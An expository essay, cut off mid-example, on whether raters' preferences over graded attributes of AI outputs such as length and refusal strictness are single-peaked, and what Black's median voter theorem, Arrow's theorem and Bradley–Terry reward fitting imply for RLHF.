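# Single-peaked rater preferences and the median voter theorem for graded attributes of AI outputs

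## Graded attributes, disagreeing raters and the argument for the median

A language model can answer the same request briefly or at length, and readers disagree about which length is best. OpenAI demonstrated the range in *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, a guide for software developers, by asking GPT-5 mini three times for a poem about a boy and his first dog and changing only the verbosity setting. The model used 560 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) on low, 849 on medium and 1,288 on high. OpenAI kept the same three settings on its later GPT-5.2 models. Someone who wants a few lines for a birthday card will probably prefer the shortest poem, while a teacher reading aloud to a class may want the longest.

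Such differences of taste are common in the data that developers use for training. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two collections of human judgments about pairs of answers. In MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs and four raters per pair, raters disagreed about which answer was better on about 39% of the pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs and three to five raters per pair, they disagreed on 24%. (These figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.) For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. When the researchers sorted samples of the disagreements by cause, the amount of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Refusals to answer were another source of disagreement. The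 researchers attributed most of the disagreement to taste or unclear prompts rather than carelessness, but they agreed only moderately well with each other when sorting the causes. Their Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A developer who trains one model for everybody still has to choose a length. The median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948 as a result about committees, seems to offer a principled way to do so. If people differ only in their favorite point on a shared scale, and like other points less the further they are from it, then the middle person's favorite beats every other point in a majority vote. Whether this applies to language model outputs depends on the people, the scale and the training method.

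### Levels, raters and votes

A graded attribute is a property of an output that comes in ordered levels, such as length in words, formality, caution or strictness of refusal. Some levels are counted and others are judged. Under the guidelines of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgments of model outputs, raters grade verbosity on a numbered scale where 1 is the most succinct and 3 is intermediate. They judge length relative to what the prompt calls for, so two responses with the same word count can receive different grades. Word count and judged verbosity are therefore separate attributes, and an argument about one may not hold for the other.

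A rater is a person who judges outputs to help developers train or test a model. Each rater's ideal level is the one he or she likes best. The median rater is the one whose ideal has at most half of all ideals below it and at most half above it. If five raters want answers of 80, 120, 200, 350 and 900 words, the median rater is the one who wants 200.

Raters seldom state their ideals. They usually make pairwise comparisons, picking the better of two outputs for the same prompt. If every rater compared the same two outputs, the result would be a majority vote between them. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in such a one-on-one vote. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied these votes in the eighteenth century. In the example with five raters, assume that each rater likes a length less the further it lies from their ideal on either side. Then 200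 words beats 330 words, the average of the five ideals, by three votes to two, because the raters who want 80, 120 and 200 words all prefer the shorter answer.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, examined how far rating outputs resembles voting. Raters correspond to voters, and outputs, each together with its prompt, correspond to candidates. But an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has unlimited possible outputs. An election also yields a winner, while training on comparisons yields a rule for scoring any output, including outputs that no rater has seen. Voters in the theory usually rank all the candidates, but a rater sees only a few pairs, so the majority votes in the median argument are mostly hypothetical. They describe what raters would choose if all of them compared every pair of levels.

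### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

There may be no Condorcet winner at all. Take three raters and three lengths:

| Rater | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | medium | long |
| 2 | medium | long | short |
| 3 | long | short | medium |

Short beats medium by two votes to one, because raters 1 and 3 prefer it. Medium beats long by two to one, with the votes of raters 1 and 2. Long beats short by two to one, with the votes of raters 2 and 3. Each length loses to another, so the majority votes don't form a coherent ranking even though each rater has one.

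Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered procedures for combining people's rankings into one collective ranking, and he set conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states as five. The procedure must work for any rankings people might have (unrestricted domain). Its result must always be a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place that option higher. No person may be a dictator, someone whose strict preferences always prevail. The collective order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options.

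Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to models that learn from human feedback and concluded that no voting rule lets raters align a model with everyone while respecting democratic norms. But the paper's list of Arrow's conditions leaves out unrestricted domain, the condition most open to doubt for an attribute such as length. A rater who loves long answers, tolerates short ones and dislikes medium ones most is possible but odd. Majority voting always respects unanimity and compares options two at a time, but it can't guarantee a ranking because some combinations of raters' rankings produce cycles. If those combinations never occur, majority voting always produces a ranking.

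Limiting the rankings is thus one way out of Arrow's theorem, or what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an "escape route". (Another is to use more information than the order of two options, such as their positions in each person's full ranking.) Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining many people's preferences, also presents single-peaked preferences as an escape and includes human feedback for language models among its applications. A rater is single-peaked if, on each side of their ideal level, they always prefer the nearer of two levels. Rater 3 in the table breaks this rule by preferring short to medium, even though medium is nearer to their ideal, long. If rater 3 ranked the lengths long, medium, short instead, medium would beat both of the others by two votes to one, and medium is also the median of the three ideals.

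### From comparisons to a reward

Developers influence the length of outputs through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rather than by holding votes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. The developer first needs a language model that can follow instructions. The developer then collects comparisons from raters and uses them to fit a reward model, which gives each output a single score. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that computes the score from the model's internal representation of the prompt and output. In the last step, the original model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the original model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal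 of this step as the average reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behavior.

Fitting the scores requires an assumption about how scores lead to choices. For most preference training, according to Lambert, that assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one output to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. With r(A) for the score of output A, the formula is

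P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a chance of one half. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible, which amounts to minimizing a sum of losses. The logistic loss for one comparison is

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

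Suppose a medium answer scores 1.5 and a short answer scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives the probability that a rater prefers the medium answer as 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. If the rater chooses the medium answer, the loss is about 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If the rater chooses the short answer, the loss is about 1.31, and the fitting procedure narrows the gap between the scores.

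If ten raters make this comparison and seven choose medium and three choose short, the loss is smallest when the predicted chance of choosing medium equals the observed share of 0.7. This happens at a gap of log(7/3), or about 0.85, where the average loss is about 0.61. Widening the gap to 3 would raise the average to about 0.95, because the three dissenting choices would add much more loss. With only two options, a Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives the majority's choice the higher score, and a larger majority produces a larger gap.

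A seven-to-three split produces the same fitted gap whether it comes from ten people who share one wavering taste or ten people with firm, opposed tastes. Halpern and colleagues point out that the usual method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. Zhang and colleagues found evidence against this view for a large share of real disagreements. They also trained Bradley–Terry reward models on both collections and found that the models' scores favored one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every individual judgment.

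Three or more options create a further difficulty, because one score per option has to account for all the pairs at once. If short scores above medium and medium above long, short must score above long. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent human preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. For the three raters in the table, a Bradley–Terry fit with equally many comparisons of each pair gives all three lengths the same score. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters divide two to one.

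The same paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially as the number of responses grows. Where those assumptions hold, a reward model is unlikely to be able to follow the majority across many responses. But an odd number of raters with single-peaked preferences on a common scale cannot produce a cycle, however many levels the scale has. If raters judge length this way, the paper's assumptions fail for outputs that differ only in length, and the result does not apply to them.

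### The argument in four premises

The case for the median as the natural outcome of training on human comparisons can now be put as follows, for one attribute and one kind of prompt:

1. The levels of the attribute lie on one axis, a single left-to-right order that all raters share.
2. Each rater has a single peak on that axis.
3. The median rater's ideal level therefore wins a majority vote against every other level.
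4. The reward model that developers fit to the raters' comparisons gives its highest score to that level.

If all of this is true, ordinary RLHF pushes a language model toward the level that a majority of raters would prefer to any other, even though no one asks the raters for their ideal levels or holds a vote.

If the levels form a shared axis and every rater has a single peak on it, the median ideal wins by theorem, because the median rater and everyone on one side of that rater always make up at least half of the group. Black's result is cleanest for an odd number of raters, since votes can tie when the number is even. Anyone who doubts that the median ideal would win therefore has to doubt one of these two conditions. Both are empirical, and they may hold for length but not for strictness of refusal, or for one kind of prompt but not another.

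No theorem about voting implies the claim about the reward model. A reward model learns from the pairs the developer showed raters, and the logistic loss does not count majorities level by level. Halpern and colleagues explain that, even with unlimited data and unrestricted scores, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs by their Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers the output to a random alternative from the pool of compared outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a theorem of Ge and colleagues for a case where the scores are restricted. If rewards must be linear in the features of the outputs, the Bradley–Terry fit can depart from the majority's ranking even when a linear reward could have reproduced it exactly. The fourth premise thus needs further conditions on the outputs that raters compare and on the form of the reward. Without them, the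 reward can be highest at a level other than the median ideal, even if every rater has a single peak and the median ideal beats every rival.

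## What it means for a preference to be single-peaked

Black expected committee members' preferences to form single-peaked curves when they voted on quantities such as the legal school-leaving age, as Vlek (2009) recounts in *Duncan Black*, a set of slides on Black's 1948 paper. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) illustrates the idea with income tax. It would be surprising if a politician whose favorite rate is 20% ranked 70% second and 40% third.

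To state this exactly for a rater, write a < b when level a lies to the left of level b on the axis, and a ≻ b when the rater prefers a to b. Let p be the rater's ideal level. The rater is single-peaked on that axis if, for any two levels a and b,

if p ≤ b < a or a < b ≤ p, then b ≻ a.

A rater with single-peaked preferences prefers level b to level a whenever b is the rater's ideal or lies between the ideal and a. The rule does not apply to levels on opposite sides of the ideal, so a rater whose ideal is 200 words may prefer 100 words to 400, or 400 to 100, and still have single-peaked preferences.

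A group of raters is single-peaked if every member's preferences are single-peaked along the same axis. As Ballester and Haeringer (2010) point out in *A characterization of the single-peaked domain*, constructing an axis for one person is trivial, because arranging the levels in the order that person ranks them puts the peak at one end. Finding an axis that everyone shares is harder. Length in words has an obvious candidate, but an attribute such as strictness of refusal may not.

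### The test on three levels

Equivalently, a preference is single-peaked if, of any three levels, the rater never ranks the middle one on the axis last. According to Elkind and colleagues, this is essentially Arrow's 1951 formulation, while the definition above follows Black.

The two versions are equivalent. Take three levels x < y < z. If the ideal is at y or to its left, a single-peaked rater prefers y to z. If the ideal is to the right of y, the rater prefers y to x. Either way, y is not the worst of the three. Conversely, suppose the middle level of any three is never the worst, and let b lie between the ideal p and some other level a. The rater likes p best and b is not the worst, so the rater prefers b to a, as the definition requires.

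A valley is a level that a rater likes less than some level on its left and some level on its right. To check ten levels for valleys, it is enough to check the eight triples of neighboring levels instead of all 120 triples. This is because if a rater likes some level less than both a level x on its left and a level z on its right, then the level they like least from x to z lies between them, and they prefer both of its neighbors to it.

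Of the three raters in the earlier majority cycle, only rater 3, who likes medium least, fails this test. Reordering the lengths would not help, because rater 1 likes long least and rater 2 likes short least, so whichever length goes in the middle is some rater's least favorite. Any two of these raters could be single-peaked on the same axis, though, and Ballester and Haeringer note that this is true of any two people ranking three options.

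### How many rankings pass

Take four lengths: 20 words (about one line), 100 words, 300 words and 1,000 words (a full treatment). There are 24 ways to rank them, of which these eight are single-peaked on the axis of length:

| Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 300 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 300 | 100 | 20 | 1,000 |
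| 300 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 20 |

Only 20 or 1,000 can come last in a single-peaked ranking, because every other length lies between two levels and would form a valley if ranked last. Likewise, for any number of levels m, one of the two ends of the axis must come last. Once that level is removed, one of the two ends of the shortened axis must take the next place up. This choice between two ends occurs m − 1 times before a single level remains, so 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings are single-peaked.

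The share of possible rankings that are single-peaked falls quickly as levels are added. It is 4 of 6 for three levels, 8 of 24 for four, 16 of 120 for five, and 512 of 3,628,800, or about one in 7,000, for ten. Raters don't rank at random, and if length matters to them in the ordinary way, their rankings of ten lengths should be single-peaked far more often than that, though a finer scale does create more places for a valley.

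### Notions that resemble it

Raters with single-peaked preferences may dislike equal distances from their ideal unequally. Many models assume symmetry, meaning that raters dislike equal distances equally, usually by making a rater's loss the distance or the squared distance from the ideal. Both give the same ranking, since squaring does not change which of two distances is larger. Symmetry excludes combinations of rankings that single-peakedness allows. Suppose that Ana ranks the lengths 100, 300, 1,000, 20 and Ben ranks them 300, 100, 20, 1,000. Both rankings are in the table. If Ana goes by distance, her ideal must lie below the midpoint between 100 and 300, because she prefers 100, and above the midpoint between 20 and 1,000, because she prefers 1,000 to 20. For Ben, both inequalities are reversed. Ana's ranking therefore requires the midpoint of the outer pair to be lower than the midpoint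 of the inner pair, and Ben's requires it to be higher, so no scale fits both. Measuring length in words fits Ben's ranking, while measuring it in ratios, so that 20 to 40 words is as large a step as 500 to 1,000, fits Ana's. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness*, find that more voting rules are safe from strategic misreporting when preferences are symmetric.

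Concavity is a stronger condition than single-peakedness. A rater's utility is concave if, for steps of equal size away from the ideal, each step lowers utility at least as much as the one before. A bell-shaped curve is single-peaked but not concave, because it flattens out in the tails. For example, someone who wants 100 words may find 3,000 words scarcely worse than 2,000. Concavity also depends on the scale, so a curve can be concave in words but not in the logarithm of words. Single-peakedness depends only on the order of the levels, so stretching the axis doesn't affect it.

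*Single-Peakedness and Strict Concavity* (Hart, 2017) shows that, for a finite group of smooth utility curves, all weighted averages are single-peaked if and only if the axis can be stretched to make every curve strictly concave, with a finite maximum. Single-peaked curves that fail this condition can have an average with a valley. For example, suppose one rater scores lengths of 20, 300 and 1,000 words at 10, 2 and 0, and another scores them at 0, 2 and 9. Each rater's scores have a single peak, but the averages are 5, 2 and 4.5. A dip in average ratings therefore does not show that any individual rater's scores dip.

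A rater who always wants more of an attribute has single-peaked preferences, with the peak at the end of the axis. Grofman's *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority* defines a single-peaked curve as one whose slope changes sign at most once, from positive to negative, and a curve that only rises meets this definition. Length has no upper limit, so a rater who always prefers longer outputs has no ideal length, but their favorite among the lengths on offer is the longest.

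Flat tops are a minor departure from single-peakedness. Many people presumably don't care whether an answer has 180 words or 220, so strictly speaking they have no single ideal length. Ballester and Haeringer mention the term "single-plateaued" for preferences that decline away from the top but not strictly. Such preferences have ties where the definition requires a strict preference, but they have no valley.

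Single-crossing preferences are easy to mistake for single-peaked ones because they too involve a line. Here, however, it is the raters who stand in line. A group is single-crossing if its members can line up so that, for every pair of levels, the preference between them switches at most once from one end of the line to the other. Consider three raters with these rankings of three lengths:

| Rater | Best | Second | Worst |
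|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 20 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Dev | 1,000 | 20 | 300 |
| Eva | 1,000 | 300 | 20 |

In this order the raters are single-crossing, but they are not single-peaked on any axis, since each length is some rater's worst. Their majority votes still agree with Dev's ranking on every pair, even though that ranking has a valley at 300. Elkind and colleagues prove that in a single-crossing group with an odd number of members, the majority votes always match the middle rater's ranking. A single valley therefore does not have to produce a cycle. Single-peakedness also does not imply single-crossing. With m levels, a single-crossing group contains at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings. That limit is seven for four levels, so the eight rankings in the earlier table cannot all belong to one single-crossing group.

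Single-peakedness describes the shape of each rater's preferences, not the spread of ideals across raters. If half the raters want 20 words, half want 1,000 and all of them prefer nearer lengths to farther ones, the group is single-peaked but badly divided. Raters may also all agree that 300 words is best and still not have single-peaked preferences. Someone who ranks the lengths 300, 20, 100, 1,000 has a valley at 100, because 100 ranks below the lengths on either side of it. A histogram of ideals with two humps therefore suggests two camps of raters, but it doesn't show whether any individual rater has two peaks.

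### A rater who wants one line or a full treatment

Some raters may really have two peaks. For example, a rater who ranks four lengths, from best to worst, as 20, 1,000, 100, 300 wants either a quick answer or a thorough one and dislikes the lengths in between, especially 300.

One possible reason is that the rater uses answers in two ways. They can read a one-line answer at a glance, or study a full treatment and rely on it, but a 300-word answer takes some time to read and still leaves out the details. If so, the valley is part of the rater's taste and would remain however clear the prompt was.

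Uncertainty about who asked the question can also produce a valley. A rater judging answers to "What is inflation?" may think it about equally likely that the question came from someone who wants a definition and from a student writing an essay. Each of these readers could have a single peak, but the rater weighs up both and gets a valley, as in the example above of averaging two people's scores. A prompt that stated the purpose would probably remove this valley. The cause matters when collecting comparisons because better prompts can fix a valley that comes from vague prompts but not one that comes from the rater's taste.

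Reordering the axis as 1,000, 20, 100, 300 gives this rater's ranking a single peak at 20. A rater who always prefers the shorter answer also fits this axis, with 20 best and 1,000 worst. But if a third rater always prefers the longer answer, no axis fits all three. The second and third raters' rankings are exact reverses, and Elkind and colleagues observe that a pair of reversed rankings leaves only two possible axes, which are the rankings themselves. Both are the ordinary axis of length, read from opposite ends, and the first rater's ranking has a valley on it. A sizeable group may well include raters at both extremes. If it doesn't, the reordered axis can still make the rankings formally single-peaked, but adjacent answers on it may differ greatly in length, and an answer in the middle of it may not be of middling length.

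A more drastic repair is to bend the axis into a circle, so that 1,000 words sits next to 20. Raters with one peak and raters with one valley then both fit, because the circle can be cut at a different point for each rater to give a line on which their preferences are single-peaked. But Elkind and colleagues report that any pattern of majority votes is possible on a circle, including cycles, so the median argument no longer has support.

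### A refusal ladder with a valley

Strictness of refusal raises the problem in a sharper form. Arrange the possible responses to a risky request on a ladder of five steps:

1. full answer
2. answer with a caveat
3. partial answer
4. explained refusal
5. bare refusal

If a rater likes the partial answer least, their ranking is not single-peaked, however they order the other four steps. The lowest-ranked step in a single-peaked ranking must be at an end of the axis, and the partial answer is in the middle.

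A rater might plausibly rank a partial answer last. Suppose a user asks about taking two medicines together, and a partial answer gives the usual doses but leaves out how the drugs interact. The user may think the answer is complete. An explained refusal at least makes it clear that something is missing and can direct the user to a pharmacist. A rater with this worry could rank the responses, from best to worst, as full, caveat, explained refusal, bare refusal, partial. A more cautious rater could dislike the partial answer because half of a dangerous recipe reveals some dangerous information and still fails the honest user. That rater might choose explained refusal, bare refusal, caveat, full, partial.

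If every rater agreed that the partial answer was worst, moving it to the far end of the axis, after the bare refusal, would give both rankings a single peak. Dropping the partial answer from the options would also work, because removing a level never creates a valley. Reordering can fail when other raters see the partial answer as a reasonable compromise. Suppose a permissive rater ranks the five steps in the order of the ladder, from full answer to bare refusal, and a strict rater ranks them explained refusal, bare refusal, partial, caveat, full. Among the full answer, the partial answer and the bare refusal, the permissive rater likes the bare refusal least, the strict rater likes the full answer least, and the rater who worries about misleading half-answers likes the partial answer least. No axis makes all three rankings single-peaked, because whichever of these options lies between the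 other two is some rater's least favorite.

A much milder disagreement between just two raters can have the same effect. The permissive rater is unchanged, but the strict rater now ranks the outputs explained refusal, bare refusal, caveat, partial, full. This rater wants a refusal or, failing that, an answer with a warning. Neither rater ranks the partial answer last, but no shared axis makes both rankings single-peaked. Among the full, caveated and partial answers and the explained refusal, the permissive rater likes the explained refusal least and the strict rater likes the full answer least, so those two must be at the ends. Both raters prefer the caveated answer to the partial one, so it would have to be next to the full answer for the permissive rater and next to the explained refusal for the strict rater. It can't be next to both, because the partial answer also has to go between the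 ends.

This is the second of two patterns in a result by Ballester and Haeringer, who proved that a group fits some axis if and only if it avoids both. The first pattern has three raters and three levels, and each rater ranks a different level worst, as in the majority cycle. The second has two raters and four levels. The raters rank three of the levels in opposite orders, and both prefer the fourth level to the one in the middle of those orders. Checking three levels at a time is therefore a complete test only when the axis is known in advance. If the axis is unknown, every triple can contain a level that no rater ranks worst, and the group may still fit no axis.

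The weaker condition, which Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026) call Arrow's version of single-peakedness, as distinct from Black's, in *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, still rules out majority cycles when the number of raters is odd. A group of these permissive and strict raters would therefore have coherent majority votes. But the raters would have no common left-to-right order in which to place their ideals, so there would be no median rater.

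## Black's median voter theorem and its limits

If an odd number of raters have single-peaked preferences on the same axis, then by Black's theorem the median rater's ideal level is the Condorcet winner.

The proof works by counting. The ideals of the n raters, ordered from left to right, are p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ pₙ, and m is the middle one, in position (n + 1)/2.

1. Take any level a above m.
2. The median rater and everyone before them in the order have ideals at or below m. That makes at least (n + 1)/2 raters.
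3. For each of these raters, m is either the ideal itself or lies between the ideal and a. By the definition of single-peakedness, the rater prefers m to a.
4. Since (n + 1)/2 is more than half of n, m beats a.

If a is below m, the same argument works with the median rater and everyone after them. Vlek recounts that Black proved the theorem in essentially this way. There can be no second Condorcet winner, because it would have to beat m.

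Take seven raters whose ideal lengths are 80, 120, 150, 200, 300, 500 and 900 words. The median is 200 and the mean is 2,250/7, or about 321. These are the votes of 200 words against three rivals, with each rater identified by their ideal:

| Rival | Prefer 200 words | Prefer the rival | Could go either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 200, 300, 500, 900 | 80, 120, 150 | none |
| 300 | 80, 120, 150, 200 | 300, 500, 900 | none |
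| 321 | 80, 120, 150, 200 | 500, 900 | 300 |

In the last vote, one rater's ideal, 300, lies between the two options, so single-peakedness doesn't determine that rater's choice. The rater would presumably pick 321, which is much nearer, but 200 would still win four votes to three.

### Distance and strength of feeling

The proof uses only the order of the levels and the place of each ideal in that order. If the rater who wants 900 words wanted 9,000 instead, the mean would jump from 321 to about 1,479, while the median would stay at 200. Strength of feeling makes no difference either. The three raters who want 300 words or more might find a 200-word answer nearly useless, and the other four might barely care, but 200 would still beat 300 by four to three. (Whether this makes the median a poor target is a separate matter.)

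Distances can affect votes between levels other than the median ideal. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, shows that if an odd number of raters always prefer the nearer of two levels, the majority vote always matches the median rater's preference. In the example, 80 words would then beat the mean of 321 four to three, because 80 is 120 words from the median ideal of 200 and 321 is 121 words from it. If raters judged nearness by ratio, 321 would win four to three, because it is 1.6 times the median ideal, while the median ideal is 2.5 times 80. The median ideal beats both levels on either scale.

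*Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (Nakada and Yoshimura, 2026) shows that this insensitivity singles out the median. Among rules that choose one or more levels for an odd number of single-peaked raters, only the median rule meets three requirements. First, the rule never chooses a level if every rater prefers some other level. Second, its choice stays the same if the lowest and highest ideals move but remain the lowest and highest. Third, it also chooses any level that could beat a chosen one under some single-peaked preferences with the same ideals. The median rule suits a developer who knows the raters' ideals but not how they rank the other levels.

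The median also gives raters no reason to misreport their ideals. If a developer took the mean, the rater who wants 900 words could bring it to exactly 900 by claiming to want 4,950. With the median, any claim above 200 leaves the result at 200, and any claim below 200 lowers it, which is worse for that rater. Likewise, raters who want fewer than 200 words can only raise the median or leave it unchanged by misreporting, and the median rater already gets their ideal length.

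### From a winner to a ranking

A reward model scores every output, so a developer needs to know whether majority votes put all the levels in order. They do if the number of raters is odd and every rater's preferences are single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues give two proofs of this result.

One proof that cycles are impossible starts by supposing that three levels x < y < z form one. Then a majority prefers one of the other levels, a, to y, and a majority prefers the remaining level, b, to a. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one rater, so some rater prefers b to a and a to y. That rater ranks y last, which a single-peaked rater cannot do because y lies between the other two levels. Longer cycles are also impossible because, without ties, each would contain a cycle among three of its levels.

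The other proof builds the ranking from the top. It places the median ideal first and removes it from the options. The remaining preferences are still single-peaked, so the theorem applies again and gives second place, and so on. Suppose the only options are the seven raters' ideals, and each rater prefers options closer in word count to their own ideal. Once 200 is removed, the rater who wanted it moves to 150. The new median is 150, which takes second place. Continuing this way gives the ranking 200, 150, 120, 300, 80, 500, 900.

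That is also the median rater's own ranking, as Miller's result implies. If raters don't go by distance, the collective ranking may match nobody's. Elkind and colleagues give an example that works like this with four lengths:

| Rater | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 3 | 300 | 100 | 20 | 1,000 |

The majority ranking is 100, 300, 20, 1,000, which differs from all three. This can happen because a different rater may be in the middle after each removal. But the majority ranking is always single-peaked on the same axis. When two levels are on the same side of the median ideal, the median rater and everyone whose ideal is on the other side prefer the nearer level, and together they are a majority. A reward that followed the majority exactly would therefore rise with length up to the median ideal and fall after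 it.

Because there are no cycles, finding the winner also takes fewer votes. Seven levels make 21 pairs, but six votes are enough if the winner of each vote faces the next level, and the median ideal wins whatever the order. In the cycle among short, medium and long answers described earlier, however, whichever length enters last wins.

### How this escapes Arrow's theorem

Starr and Kravitz (2009), in *Salvaging Majority Rule*, point out that pairwise majority voting can meet Arrow's other conditions if unrestricted domain is dropped. When raters can have any preferences, it fails only the condition that the result must always be a ranking. It meets that condition when the number of raters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked.

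The group's first choice is always the median rater's, but the median rater is not a dictator in Arrow's sense, because a dictator would prevail whatever the others wanted. Which rater is the median depends on the others' preferences. If the rater who wants 150 words came to want 250, the median would move to 250, and the rater who wants 200 would lose the vote between 200 and 250.

### Even numbers and indifferent raters

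If the rater who wants 900 words leaves, six remain, and the two middle ideals are 150 and 200. Any two lengths from 150 to 200 tie at three votes each. A length outside that range loses to the nearer end of it by at least four to two. With an even number of single-peaked raters, no level in the range from one middle ideal to the other can be beaten, and there is a Condorcet winner only if that range contains just one of the levels on offer. In Black's committee, according to Vlek, the chair would decide a tie.

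With many raters, the two middle ideals will often be close enough that the choice does not matter. But if half the raters want 20 words and half want 1,000, every length from 20 to 1,000 is unbeaten.

An even number of raters can also keep majority votes from producing a consistent ranking. Suppose two raters rank the lengths medium, short, long, and two rank them long, medium, short. Long ties with short and with medium, yet all four raters prefer medium to short. Elkind and colleagues note that outright wins still form no cycle, so the inconsistency comes only from ties.

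Ties in the raters' own preferences can do more damage. A flat top is harmless: Barberà and Moreno (2008), in *Top Monotonicity*, credit Peter Fishburn with extending Black's result to raters who like a whole range of levels best. But indifference between levels away from the ideal can bring cycles back. According to *Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties* (2016), majority preference need not be transitive when raters' rankings would be single-peaked only after someone broke their ties in a suitable way. Nine raters are enough to show this:

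| Raters | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | short | medium and long, tied | |
| 3 | medium | long | short |
| 2 | long | short and medium, tied | |

The first four raters might stop reading after a few lines and not care how much follows. None of the nine ranks medium below both short and long. If indifferent raters abstain, short beats medium four to three, medium beats long three to two, and long beats short five to four.

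If indifferent raters chose the level nearer to their ideal instead, medium would beat short by five to four and long by seven to two. Medium is the median ideal, so Black's theorem predicts this result. Making raters choose between outputs therefore helps if they lean toward their ideal, but if they pick at random, the cycle would remain on average.

### When some raters have valleys

Any large group will probably include some raters whose preferences aren't single-peaked on the shared axis. Suppose that 1,000 raters vote and none is indifferent between any two levels. Of these, 900 have single-peaked preferences on that axis, and the other 100 may have any preferences. We number the ideals of the 900 from left to right.

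Any level above the 501st ideal loses a vote against the 501st ideal. By the same reasoning as in the theorem, the first 501 conforming raters prefer the 501st ideal, and they are a majority of the 1,000 even if everyone else votes the other way. Similarly, any level below the 400th ideal loses to the 400th ideal, because the 501 conforming raters from the 400th to the 900th prefer the 400th ideal. So no level outside the band from the 400th to the 501st ideal can be the Condorcet winner.

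The band for a Condorcet winner is slightly narrower, because a Condorcet winner must win every vote, not just avoid losing. In a vote between the 500th ideal and any level above it, at least 500 raters prefer the 500th ideal, so the higher level can at best tie. Likewise, any level below the 401st ideal can at best tie with the 401st. A Condorcet winner must therefore lie between the 401st and 500th ideals. Miller derives similar bands for voting rules that require more than a simple majority.

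For a large group in which a share ε of raters doesn't conform, the band runs approximately

from the (½ − ε)/(1 − ε) quantile to the ½/(1 − ε) quantile

of the conforming ideals. With 10% nonconforming, that is from the 44th to the 56th percentile. With 20% it is from about the 38th to the 63rd, and with 30% from the 29th to the 71st. At 50% the band covers all the conforming ideals and gives no useful limit. How much a given band matters depends on how closely the ideals cluster. The 44th and 56th percentiles might be 190 and 215 words in one group, and 100 and 600 in a group with two camps.

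The band limits where a Condorcet winner can be, but there may not be one. Consider this group:

| Raters | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | short | medium | long |
| 160 | medium | long | short |
| 300 | long | medium | short |
| 100 | long | short | medium |

Without the last 100 raters, who rank medium last, medium beats short by 460 to 440 and long by 600 to 300. With them, short beats medium by 540 to 460, medium beats long by 600 to 400, and long beats short by 560 to 440. A tenth of the raters can turn a vote with a clear winner into a cycle, though they could do so here only because medium led short by just 20 votes.

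Some evidence suggests that such cycles become less likely as more raters have single-peaked preferences. *Partial Single-Peakedness* describes a 1969 study in which the political scientist Richard Niemi simulated votes on three options. The majority votes were more likely to form a ranking when a larger share of voters had single-peaked preferences and when the group was larger. But Niemi drew voters' rankings at random from all possible rankings, and real raters' valleys may be concentrated on one level, as in the table.

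### A weaker condition for the median to win

The proof of Black's theorem only compares the median ideal with other levels, so a valley that doesn't affect any of those comparisons can't stop the median ideal from winning. Barberà and Moreno use this fact to define top monotonicity, a weaker condition than single-peakedness. For raters who each have one favorite and no ties, it requires a rater to prefer level y to level z whenever y lies between the rater's ideal and z and is another rater's ideal. Single-peakedness requires this even when y is no one's ideal.

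The median ideal is always some rater's ideal, so the same counting argument applies. Single-crossing groups also satisfy top monotonicity, which explains why the median can win even when a group's preferences are not single-peaked on any axis.

An example from Barberà and Moreno, restated in lengths, shows how much disorder the condition permits:

| Rater | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
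| 1 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 300 | 20 | 100 |
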